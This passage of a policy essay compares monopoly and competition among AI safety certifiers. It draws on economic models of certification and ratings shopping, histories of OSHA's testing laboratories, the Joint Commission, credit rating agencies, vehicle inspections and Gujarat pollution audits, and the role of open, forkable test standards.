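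The outcome in the example also depends on no product being harmful. Suppose quality ran from −1 to 1, so that half the products were worse than useless to their buyers. The average would be 0, and a certificate given to every product would sell for nothing. The certifier would do best with a pass mark at 0, which is the minimal standard in Lizzeri's result. So even a profit-maximizing monopolist would keep out products that hurt the customer. But an AI model that helps a stranger culture a pathogen may be very useful to the company that buys it, and the certifier would have no profit motive to screen for harm to outsiders.

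Quality is fixed in this example, but real developers decide how much to spend on safety. If a certificate revealed nothing, a careless developer would get the same price as a careful one, so nobody would spend anything on safety, and buyers would eventually stop paying. In *A monopolistic market for certification*, Albano and Lizzeri (1997) let sellers choose a costly level of quality and found that the monopolist then provides noisy signals, so buyers learn something about quality, but less than the certifier could tell them.

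Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, suppose a rival offers to reveal exact quality for a fee of 0.1, and the incumbent responds by giving away its empty certificates. A seller with quality 0.9 would get 0.5 with the incumbent's certificate and 0.8, after the fee, with the rival's. Everyone above 0.6 switches. The average quality of those who stay drops to 0.3, so everyone above 0.4 now does better by switching, and this continues until only sellers below 0.2 remain. If competition pushes the rival's fee towards zero, almost all the remaining sellers switch too. The example assumes that the rival always reports the truth, so it excludes the main worry about competing certifiers.

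The model gives reason to doubt that a private monopoly would voluntarily publish detailed results. It is a weaker objection to a public body, which need not maximise profit, or to a monopoly legally required to publish its scores. A pass/fail label also does not prove that the certifier is a monopoly. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper, notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. However, Underwriters Laboratories has had officially recognised competitors for decades.

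### Underwriters Laboratories and the workplace rules

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 to set and enforce workplace safety rules. Some rules allowed employers to use certain equipment only if an independent laboratory had tested it. Twenty-three provisions named two laboratories, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. A few named them only as examples of a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", a term OSHA had never defined. OSHA classed 13 others as allowing only UL or Factory Mutual. For instance, any fire extinguisher on a truck carrying explosives had to be approved by one of the two.

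Much of this account comes from Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), a trade magazine article that openly sides with MET, a small Baltimore laboratory. In 1973 OSHA published a procedure for recognising other laboratories, but never put it into practice. MET applied in May 1974. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained to OSHA in 1976 and 1977, and received reassuring letters. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled, promising new rules by March 1984. In a January 1984 analysis, OSHA admitted that it had created a "duopoly", and that this might even be a monopoly because only one of the two laboratories tested some of the equipment. OSHA still missed the deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and an irritated federal judge gave the agency 120 days.

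In April 1988, OSHA's new rule, *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (OSHA, 1988), deleted both laboratories' names and created a procedure for any competent laboratory to apply for recognition. Almost nobody defended the old arrangement. UL's own representative told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." One contractors' association did argue that the public relied on familiar labels and could find a change confusing.

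OSHA's economic assessment found that the system before the change had produced safe equipment, so bad testing was not the reason for reform. It reasoned that because testing fees were a very small part of a product's cost, manufacturers would pay even a large increase, and the laboratories had little incentive to control their costs. OSHA estimated the market for the testing its rules required at $70 million to $100 million a year. UL received about $50 million of this, Factory Mutual $5 million, and other independent laboratories a combined $5 million to $10 million. Laboratories affiliated with manufacturers received the rest.

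OSHA expected 25 to 50 laboratories to apply, and it expected competition to lower fees and shorten waiting times without reducing safety. It conceded that it had no quantitative basis for predicting a net benefit. Laboratories did enter the market, but more slowly than OSHA's estimate suggests. More than ten had recognition by 1995, according to Compliance Engineering. GAO, which audits for Congress, counted 15 in *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012), and the testing company Intertek put the number at 19 in *30-Year Anniversary of NRTL Recognition* (2019). MET's product certification staff grew from one employee to 25 by 1992.

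UL nevertheless stayed dominant. Compliance Engineering estimated in 1995 that it had at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment, and well over 90% for components. (These figures aren't directly comparable with OSHA's, which cover only tests required by OSHA's rules.) Reputation probably explains part of this, since insurers and local building inspectors had known UL's mark for decades. The magazine also reports that customers could now get competing quotes, and that costs had fallen and waiting times had improved dramatically. This is weak evidence, because the magazine was sympathetic to competition and gives no figures for costs or waiting times.

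OSHA's treatment of the incumbents may have slowed their rivals too. The 1988 rule gave UL and Factory Mutual five years of temporary recognition without an application, to avoid a gap in which no laboratory could approve equipment. During that time MET could use only the few dozen standards OSHA had approved for it and had to wait for permission to add more or to use its other sites, while UL could adopt new standards and open new offices without permission. When the five years ended in 1993, OSHA let the temporary status continue. MET sued a third time, and the judge found that OSHA was prolonging the advantage it had promised to remove.

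By then OSHA's lead auditor had also concluded that several of UL's programmes, which let manufacturers do part of the testing, appeared to go beyond the agency's interpretation of its own rules. There was no proof that the programmes endangered anyone, and OSHA could hardly close UL. In March 1995 OSHA issued a new interpretation that allowed a laboratory to accept a manufacturer's test data in specified circumstances, provided the laboratory kept the final decision. UL received full recognition that June. The new interpretation applied to every laboratory and may have been sensible, but it is hard to imagine OSHA changing its interpretation to accommodate MET. This is a weakness in the premise about clear responsibility, because OSHA couldn't realistically suspend UL even though everyone knew UL was responsible for its certificates.

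There is less evidence on safety than on entry. OSHA's assurance that workers would be just as safe was a forecast, and the number of laboratories can't confirm it. Confirming it would require accident or product failure rates from before and after 1988.

### The Joint Commission and American hospitals

The Joint Commission is a private organisation that inspects hospitals. Hospitals call its approval accreditation, although in ISO's terms it is closer to certification. The approval is valuable because a hospital must meet certain conditions before Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, will pay it. From 1965, the Medicare statute treated hospitals accredited by the Commission as meeting those conditions. The Commission's authority was automatic and outside the oversight of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare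 (MDedge, *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight*, 2008).

This privilege was not a strict monopoly, because hospitals could instead choose a review by a state agency or accreditation from the American Osteopathic Association, according to the National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*. Most still chose the Joint Commission, which accredited 88% of the country's hospitals by 2008, according to *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority* (2008), a notice from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses.

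Critics had complained for years that the Commission missed serious deficiencies. According to a Harvard Kennedy School memo, it also almost never refused accreditation and rarely revoked it, even after serious malpractice. A certificate that nearly every hospital gets looks a lot like the one in Lizzeri's model, but the high pass rate could also mean that the threat of losing Medicare income leads hospitals to fix their faults before the inspectors leave. Independent inspections of the same hospitals would help show which explanation is closer to the truth. The complaints favour the less flattering one, although they don't show how often the Commission missed serious deficiencies.

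In July 2008 Congress overrode President Bush's veto of a Medicare bill that ended the Commission's special status. The Commission had to apply to CMS like any other accrediting body and show that its requirements were at least as strict as Medicare's. It would have to reapply every six years, or sooner if CMS required it. Credentialing Resource Center's *Medical Staff Alert* (2008) reported that Congress allowed two years for the change to avoid a break in hospitals' status. CMS approved the Commission's hospital programme in 2009.

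A competitor, Det Norske Veritas (DNV), received the same authority from CMS in September 2008, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS approves Joint Commission's hospital deeming authority*. The new law does not explain all of this. DNV was approved only about two months after the vote and had probably been preparing for longer, and the Harvard memo describes competitors gaining ground as criticism of the Commission grew. The clearest change was that CMS could now judge the Commission's hospital programme. CMS was already willing to use penalties short of removal. It had supervised the Commission's separate programme for critical access hospitals, which are mostly small and rural, and in October 2008 it approved that programme only conditionally. CMS's *Approval of the Joint Commission's Continued Deeming Authority for Critical Access Hospitals* (2009) removed the condition the following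 June.

It is much harder to say whether patients benefited, because the accounts of the reform describe who gained and lost authority but don't compare hospital quality or accreditation prices before and after. The Commission's history is decent evidence that a certifier can go for decades without effective oversight once a statute names it, but not that competition made hospitals safer.

### Shared standards, several laboratories, one recogniser

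In 1988 OSHA opened certification to competition while keeping other parts of the system shared. It considered letting laboratories declare themselves competent, but dropped the idea after commenters warned that incompetent ones would take advantage. A laboratory must show OSHA that it has suitable staff and equipment, inspects factories, controls the use of its mark, and is independent of the manufacturers and employers concerned. It also needs a fair procedure for handling complaints. A consumer affairs expert had urged OSHA to require the complaints procedure, citing the Hydrolevel case among other things. The rule provided for visits to each applicant and 60 days of public comment, and OSHA can revoke recognition.

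Recognition covers particular products, so a laboratory could qualify for safety cans and nothing else. This partly answers the premise that experts are scarce. In AI, one laboratory might be competent to test whether a model helps with biological weapons and another to test whether it helps with hacking, and neither would need to hire the other's specialists.

The laboratories work from shared test standards. OSHA chose not to write these itself, and generally accepted standards from recognised consensus bodies while reserving the right to reject them. At the time, UL had developed most of the relevant standards and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had adopted them, so UL's rivals often tested products against standards that UL had drafted. OSHA had ended the legal duopoly over certification, but UL kept much of its influence over what the tests required. The arrangement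 continues. OSHA's *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2026) updates the common list and changes which standards several laboratories may use.

Laboratories testing to the same written standards told OSHA that their practices varied slightly, but that their internal controls kept results within an acceptable range. OSHA accepted this because it had no evidence that the differences affected safety. That might be good enough for a fire extinguisher that either works or doesn't, but a buyer comparing AI models with refusal rates of 98% and 95% would need to know how much results differed between laboratories.

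OSHA, which alone recognises the laboratories that certify products under its programme, developed the kind of backlog that critics expect of a single certifier. GAO found that four people were running the whole programme in 2012. The 13 applications OSHA had recently approved had taken between one and five years. Of the 29 still waiting, 12 had been under review for more than five years, longer than the recognition would last. Some applications came from established laboratories that wanted to add a site or a type of product. A similar delay in AI could leave laboratories waiting for permission to test for a danger that newer models had already made worse. GAO pointed out that other federal agencies let outside organisations do some of the checking while keeping the important decisions for themselves, and the Labor Department agreed to review its procedures. Narayanan and colleagues suggest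 a similar arrangement for AI, in which existing accreditors such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States would check the certifiers by default.

OSHA's model works less well for tests that must stay secret. Manufacturers can read an electrical safety standard in advance and design a product to pass it, which is usually desirable because a product that passes is safer. But once developers can train on a refusal test's prompts, a model can pass without being safer. Several laboratories could still share a published method, but someone would have to decide which of them may have access to the prompts.

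Manufacturers also choose which recognised laboratory to use, and pay its fees. OSHA requires a laboratory to be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, but it still has an incentive to win their business.

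## What happens when certifiers compete for clients

If a developer can try several laboratories and choose which result to publish, an unsafe model can get a certificate even when no laboratory favors its clients.

### Three tries at an honest test

Suppose each certifier does its best with an imperfect test, but wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time. A developer takes an unsafe model to three certifiers and shows buyers only the best result. If the certifiers' mistakes are independent, all three fail the model with probability 0.8³, so the developer gets at least one certificate with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With ten certifiers, the probability is about 89%.

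A single certifier doesn't necessarily prevent this. If it lets a developer retest on fresh prompts and keeps failures confidential, three attempts there could help the developer as much as one attempt at each of three rivals.

In practice the mistakes probably aren't independent, because certifiers that use the same prompts and scoring code will often pass the same unsafe models. A simple assumption is that all three certifiers reach the same verdict with probability *r* and otherwise err independently. (*r* is then also the correlation between any two certifiers' verdicts.) The unsafe model gets a certificate with probability 0.2*r* + 0.488(1 − *r*), which is 34% when *r* is 0.5 and 20% when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, a second verdict always matches the first, so it helps neither a developer shopping for a certificate nor a buyer seeking a second opinion.

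Hidden failures also make the certificates of safe models less valuable. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are unsafe, that a safe model passes any one test 90% of the time and an unsafe model 20% of the time, and that mistakes are independent. If each developer could take only one test, 76 models would pass, and 4 of them (about 5%) would be unsafe. If every developer could take three tests and publish only one pass, about 90 models would get certificates, and about 11% of those would be unsafe. A rule requiring developers to publish all three results would not change the results, but it would let buyers distinguish a model that passed every test from one that passed only once.

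| What buyers see | Safe models | Unsafe models | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, other results hidden | 79.9 | 9.8 | 11% |
| Three passes out of three | 58.3 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Two passes out of three | 19.4 | 1.9 | 9% |
| One pass out of three | 2.2 | 7.7 | 78% |

Correlated mistakes weaken this benefit too. With *r* at 0.5, about 3% of the models with three passes would be unsafe, roughly ten times the share in the table.

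The rule would have to cover every attempt. A careful developer might volunteer all its results, but buyers couldn't be sure it hadn't withheld any. And if developers can get an informal reading before the official test, they can skip the test after a bad reading and leave no record. Someone therefore has to register each attempt before anyone knows the result.

### Two models of inflated ratings

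Much of the theory of certification shopping concerns credit rating agencies, firms that grade bonds and similar investments by how likely the borrower is to repay. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) model how ratings can become too generous even if each agency is honest. Every agency makes an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, so its mistakes average out. But the issuer (the company or bank selling the asset) can look at several ratings and publish the most favourable, and investors don't account for this selection.

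The incentive to shop for ratings depends on how much the agencies disagree. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and the agencies' estimates follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 1. The better of two independent estimates will average about 100.6. If a second rating costs 2, the issuer won't buy it. For an asset so complicated that the standard deviation is 10, the better of two averages 105.6, so the second rating is worth buying. The ratings that investors see are then too high on average, although no agency is biased. Adding agencies makes the bias worse, since the best of three estimates averages 108.5.

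Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings inflation became apparent only in the 2000s. They attribute this to the assets becoming more complex. If they are right, certification shopping in AI should be a bigger problem for questions on which competent evaluators disagree, such as whether a model would deceive its operators, than for whether it refuses a plainly worded request for a nerve agent.

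*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) drops the assumption that rating agencies are honest. In its model, agencies may understate risk to win business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies are restrained by the future income they would lose if investors caught them understating risk.

In a simplified example, a certifier earns $100,000 for passing a model and nothing for failing one, because the developer leaves without paying. A false certificate has a 20% chance of being exposed, which would cost the certifier all its future business. If that business is worth $800,000, the expected loss from lying is $160,000, which is more than the fee. If a rival takes half of that business, the expected loss falls to $80,000 and lying becomes profitable, even though the fee hasn't changed. A monopolist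 would also lie if the chance of exposure were below 12.5%, so a monopoly helps only if the certifier has enough to lose and is likely enough to be caught.

Bolton and colleagues find that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting and when they have less to lose from a damaged reputation. They also find that, if the agencies' rating policies stay the same, investors do worse with two agencies than with one because issuers can shop between them. They recommend that issuers pay before they learn the proposed rating, and that the law require disclosure of every rating an agency produces. Combining the two makes sense. Three published passes are little use if all three certifiers inflated them, and payment in advance lets a certifier fail a model and still keep the fee. The developer could still punish a strict certifier by going elsewhere next year.

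### The rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. In the early 1970s they began charging bond issuers instead and making the ratings public. One suggested reason, repeated in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), is that cheap photocopying had made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings. Issuers want high ratings because they can then borrow at lower interest rates.

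Governments added to the demand for ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, designated certain agencies "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Regulators used these agencies' ratings to decide how much capital a bank or insurer had to hold against a bond, and barred some investors from buying bonds with poor ratings. An issuer therefore needed a rating from a recognised agency even if investors privately thought little of it. By 2008 ten agencies had recognition, but Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch together had more than 90% of the market.

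The worst failures involved structured products. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the repayments in layers. Investors in the top layer were paid first and lost money only after the layers below were wiped out. This made the top layer look very safe, as long as the mortgages didn't default together. Estimating that risk took considerable judgement, and most of the relevant information came from the bank.

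The bank could also choose its agency. According to an account that Skreta and Veldkamp attribute to Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, the bank paid only for the rating it wanted. If Moody's disagreed, the bank could "tweak the numbers" or try a competitor. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

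Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, telling his board in October 2007 that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends". Issuers wanted high ratings, he explained, and investors who already owned a bond didn't want it downgraded. He also warned that unchecked competition on this basis could endanger the whole financial system.

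Both sides of the argument over certification monopolies can cite this case. A critic of monopoly can argue that official recognition protected a few firms from new rivals and guaranteed their customers, so they had little need to be accurate. A critic of competition can answer that three firms were enough for banks to pressure each one by threatening to use another. Both accounts are plausible and compatible. But a single agency with the same official status, paid only for the ratings that banks used, would still have earned more by approving more securities.

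The same agencies also rated corporate bonds, with the same official recognition, and charged the issuer, but their corporate ratings did not collapse as their mortgage ratings did. One difference is that Moody's and S&P rated essentially every taxable corporate bond publicly issued in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. They could work from public accounts, so a company gained little by refusing to hire them. A bank selling a structured product could prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding the data. Corporate bonds were also simpler, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from issuers shopping for ratings. If AI evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model properly, their position is closer to that of an agency rating structured products.

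Later reforms changed how rating agencies were paid more than how they were chosen. In June 2008 the three large agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge banks for the initial review of mortgage securities even if the banks then chose another agency. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured product, but the final Dodd–Frank Act ordered a study of the idea instead, and issuers continued to choose their own agencies.

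### Fitch's growth and the quality of ratings

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate ratings until Fitch expanded in the late 1990s. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to study how the two incumbents responded to competition between 1995 and 2006. They calculated Fitch's share of each industry from about 1.1 million bond ratings and compared industries over time, controlling for permanent differences between industries and for year-to-year changes that affected all industries.

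The incumbents' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) went with a rise of one step, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. Comparing each company with itself over time and controlling for its finances reduced the estimate to one in nine, which was only weakly significant. Among individual bonds, the estimate was a one-step rise for one in 17. A higher rating isn't necessarily a less accurate one, but there was also evidence that ratings predicted default less well when competition was high. In one specification, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

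The default result rests on few events, since only about 1% of the roughly 18,650 observations ended in default. A more basic worry is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. The study found no link between Fitch's growth and industry profits or demand for debt, and got similar results when it used only Fitch's 1995 share to predict its later share. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used a different control for unobserved features of industries and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, so the harm to corporate ratings is disputed.

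Shopping is unlikely to explain the original result, because companies couldn't suppress their Moody's and S&P ratings. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Ratings of governments complicate this explanation. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. So the effect of competition seems to depend on the rival and on regulatory pressure.

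### Car inspections in New York and Chile

When a garage passes a car that should fail its emissions test, most of the harm from the pollution falls on people other than the owner. New York licenses private garages to run these tests and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers all 28 million computer-based inspections of ordinary petrol vehicles at the state's 11,423 licensed facilities from 2007 to 2010. It measures competition by the number of other facilities within 0.2 miles, and controls for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

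Each additional competitor raised the chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. This small effect is equivalent to passing about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The researchers didn't observe cheating directly, but several comparisons make it a likely explanation. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and had no customers to lose, were no more likely to pass a car when there were more facilities nearby. The effect was about 0.25 points for cars built before 2001 and close to zero for newer ones. Mechanics can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this leaves some of its indicators unset. The rules allowed two unset indicators on the older cars and only one on the newer ones, which made the older cars easier to pass dishonestly. New facilities, which needed to attract customers, also responded about four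 times as strongly to competitors as established ones.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) reports a much larger effect in Chile. The government there auctions concessions to inspect vehicles, and about half of the local markets have a single operator. Between 2013 and 2024, it deliberately added competitors in 13 markets. The study uses more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor arrived. The pass rate at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points overall and by about 5 for emissions alone. Since 90% of vehicles had passed the emissions test before, this roughly halved the number that failed it. The increase was largest where there had been a monopoly, and nearby monitoring stations recorded about 20% more air pollution.

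The two countries' results can both be right. Barahona and colleagues argue that New York's garages already had so much competition that adding one more made little difference. When they used the New York method in Santiago, which also has many competitors, they found almost no effect. In their model, two firms share a fixed number of customers and risk losing their concessions if they cheat, so both would do better by being honest. But if either becomes lenient, the other follows.

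This is the strongest evidence here in favour of a monopoly, but it comes from a working paper, and the pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened. The authors think the firms were trying to build a reputation for easy passes in advance, but other changes in those markets could have contributed. Competition also shortened inspections by 26%, although inspectors may just have been less thorough.

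A Chilean monopolist holds a temporary concession. The government caps its price in advance, can revoke the concession and eventually holds another auction. Firms still compete in the auction, but drivers can't choose among them. Drivers pay the fee whether their cars pass or fail, so the monopolist has no particular reason to please anyone. In Lizzeri's model, by contrast, the monopolist sets its own fee and decides how much to reveal.

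### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who hired and paid auditors without changing how many there were. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator in 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly selected plants used the new system while the others stayed under the old one.

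Under the new system, each plant was assigned an auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever it reported. Engineers from independent technical colleges also did back-checks, visiting a random sample of plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements. Auditors knew that plants might be back-checked but not which ones. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate reports.

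Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants responded by reducing their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the improvement among the worst polluters.

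The plants were selected at random, so the new system probably caused these changes. Some audit firms worked under both systems during the experiment and were more honest under the new one, so the reform did not simply bring in better firms. This suggests that the dishonesty came mainly from the conditions of the job.

The experiment doesn't show which condition mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks began together at the same plants. The fixed fee was also higher than many plants had been paying, so auditors could afford to do more work. The accuracy bonus started later, but for all the auditors in the new system at once, so any further improvement in the second year could also reflect experience. Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit rules in 2015.

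### The number of certifiers or who hires them

These cases suggest that the number of certifiers matters less than who selects them. A second certifier is dangerous only if clients who want leniency can switch to it. Gujarat had many auditors, and they became far more honest once plants could no longer pick them. Barahona and colleagues accept this for car inspections as well. Where a monopoly isn't politically feasible, they suggest keeping several stations and assigning each driver to one, while letting drivers switch by trading places with another driver or paying a tax.

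Who pays a certifier seems to matter less than who can take the business elsewhere. Chilean drivers paid the inspector directly, yet monopolists failed twice as many cars on emissions as they did after a competitor arrived. Competition can even help when the people who want accurate information choose the provider. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which competition improved quality among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Analysts also get feedback much faster than rating agencies do, which may be part of the reason. Even among rating agencies, competition does not always lower quality. Becker and Milbourn also cite a case in which insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated.

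Central assignment gives one body a monopoly over selection, and if that body is captured or badly run, it could send a favoured developer to a lenient certifier. It also removes the usual reward for good work, since a careless certifier gets as many assignments as a diligent one. In Gujarat, back-checks guarded against careless work, and they may account for much of the improvement that supporters attribute to random assignment. The equivalent for an AI certificate would be for a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. If the results differed, it would still be necessary to know how much results from honest laboratories normally differ before accusing either one of leniency.

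## What an open and forkable standard changes

A second laboratory can repeat a safety test only if it can obtain the test. With an open standard, it can get the method without negotiating. If it also has permission to fork the standard and its test material, it can change them.

### What a fork can and cannot copy

Under a permissive licence, anyone can copy and modify the standard's text, harness, tasks and scoring rules. Suppose the official refusal test counts any answer that begins "I can't help with that" as a refusal, even if the model then gives the first step of the requested recipe. A university that disagreed with this rule could copy the code, change the rule and rescore the developer's published logs. If 40 of the 980 recorded refusals turn out to be partial answers, the score falls from 98% to 94%, and anyone can see that the rule change explains the whole difference.

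A university that forks a test can't use the test's name if somebody owns the trademark. If a law cites the official version, passing the fork doesn't satisfy the law. And when a developer lets an evaluator test an unreleased model, that access doesn't extend to whoever copies the evaluator's software. Before 1988, UL's rivals had a similar problem because they could use UL's standards, but OSHA's rules named UL.

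### Exit, voice and the threat of a fork

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse, leaving (exit) and complaining (voice). Standards committees mostly offer voice, and Indian Head's appeal to the fire protection association shows how little that can achieve. The right to fork adds an unusually easy kind of exit, because the people who leave take a copy of the product with them. Maintainers who know this have a reason to listen to complaints, even if nobody forks. This makes the effect hard to measure, because a project without forks may have responsive maintainers, or its users may have nowhere to go.

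Hirschman didn't think easy exit always helped. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks, and suggested that the customers who cared most about service had switched to trucks, leaving nobody to complain loudly. Similarly, a safety test may get worse if the most demanding evaluators move to a fork while the law still cites the original.

HTML, the language of web pages, is a good example of the threat of a fork influencing a standards body. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was developing an incompatible successor to HTML, and its members voted down a proposal from Mozilla and Opera to extend the existing language. Mozilla, Opera and Apple, which all made browsers, formed their own group, WHATWG, and wrote their own specification. Although the W3C had the recognised name, in 2007 it adopted WHATWG's text as the starting point for its next version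 of HTML. The two groups later published competing versions until 2019, when the W3C agreed to stop issuing its own.

WHATWG had three things that dissenters often lack. Its licence let others copy and alter the text, so the W3C could adopt it. Companies paid people to maintain the text. The users who mattered, the browser makers, were willing to switch.

The licence for ISO/IEC 42001 does not allow forks, because its copyright notice forbids modified versions. Products using the random number standard Dual_EC_DRBG could not switch to a fork with different points and still get the government's certification, which required the published points. A fork of a test of whether models help with biological weapons might not be maintained, because few people have the expertise to keep it up to date and most of them are already employed.

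### Four objections

The most serious objection to forking is that developers can pick the easiest version. A careless developer has more to gain from a lenient fork than a university has from a strict one, and each new version gives developers another result to choose from. Supporters of forking can reply that a lenient fork is at least visible. Anyone can compare its code with the original's and run a released model on both, whereas the public may never learn of a failed test at a private certifier. A buyer can also insist on a particular version. This reply is decent for models the public can use but much weaker for unreleased models, because outsiders can criticise the easy test but can't run the hard one on the model.

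Forks also make results harder to compare. If one model scores 98% on one version and another scores 95% on a different version, the hospital can't tell which model refuses more often. But scores already differ between evaluation packages that supposedly run the same test, and with an open fork a laboratory can at least find out why. The hospital still won't read a list of code changes, so somebody has to tell it which version to trust, and whoever does that has some of the power that forking was supposed to disperse.

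Volunteers also run out of money. OpenSSL, the encryption software used by most of the web's servers, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. The flaw occurred even though the code was open. The OpenBSD project and Google then each created a well-known fork, and large technology companies began paying for work on the original. OpenSSL improved, though probably more because of the money and the embarrassment than because of the forks. Funding maintenance can address the shortage, but it gives the funder influence.

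Rich companies can dominate open projects too, and the right to fork protects well-funded dissenters much better than poor ones. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supply WHATWG's steering group. When the company behind the database Redis dropped its open-source licence in March 2024, a fork called Valkey appeared within days, and in May 2025 Redis offered an open-source licence again. But Amazon, Google and Oracle backed Valkey, and a charity with the same complaint could not have done the same. Openness still helps, because other companies can fork a project that one company dominates, and the public record of changes lets everyone see more of what happened.

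### Kubernetes and Java

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many computers. Google released it in 2014, and many companies sell their own versions. Customers want a program that works on one version to work on the others, so in 2017 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, began certifying the versions.

To call a product "Certified Kubernetes", a vendor runs a public test suite on it and posts the logs in a public repository, with instructions for reproducing them. The Linux Foundation checks the submission before allowing the vendor to use the label, and the vendor must certify a recent version at least once a year to keep it. Anyone may fork Kubernetes or its tests, but the foundation owns the name and can withhold it from a version that fails.

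The method is open but has only one certifier, so the two positions in this debate are less opposed than they sound. The foundation has a monopoly over the mark, but it would struggle to abuse that monopoly unnoticed, since any rejected vendor or suspicious customer can run the same tests. The vendor does the testing, which would be worrying in many industries, but here a customer can catch a false result because it has the product and can rerun the tests.

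Sun Microsystems published the specification for the Java programming platform, and in 2005 the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, started writing an independent open-source version called Harmony. To count as compatible, Harmony had to pass a test suite that Sun controlled. Sun's licence for the specification also granted some intellectual property rights only if the implementation passed.

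Apache asked for the tests in August 2006. Sun offered them on terms that would have restricted the kinds of device people could use the tested software on. Apache couldn't accept those terms because its own licence lets people use its software for any purpose. In an open letter in April 2007, it accused Sun of breaking the rules of the Java Community Process, the body through which companies agree on Java specifications. Sun later offered the tests on easier terms to projects based largely on its own open-source code, which excluded Harmony. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and kept the restriction, although it had earlier supported Apache. Apache left the process's executive committee that December and closed Harmony in November 2011.

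Sun had a legitimate worry about incompatible versions of Java, and had sued Microsoft over one in 1997. But the tests already checked compatibility, so restricting where people could run software that had passed them served another purpose, most likely protecting Sun's income from licensing Java for phones.

Google used parts of Harmony's libraries in Android without certification, and was then in court with Oracle over Java from 2010 to 2021. A company could therefore do without certification if it could afford a decade of litigation.

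Oracle later gave another branch, Java EE, to the Eclipse Foundation, including the test suites. Opening the test suites removed the obstacle that had stopped Harmony. But Oracle kept the Java name, so the project became Jakarta EE. After talks about the old "javax" label in the code broke down, Eclipse changed that too, and developers had to edit their programs to match.

For AI, the Harmony problem would arise if a regulator published a definition of refusal while one company owned the prompts and scoring code. A rival evaluator could read the definition and write 1,000 prompts of its own, but it couldn't show that they were as hard as the official ones, so a 91% refusal rate on its prompts would not refute an official rate of 98%. The Kubernetes arrangement doesn't transfer completely to AI, because a developer could train its model on the public prompts.

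### Who may read a standard

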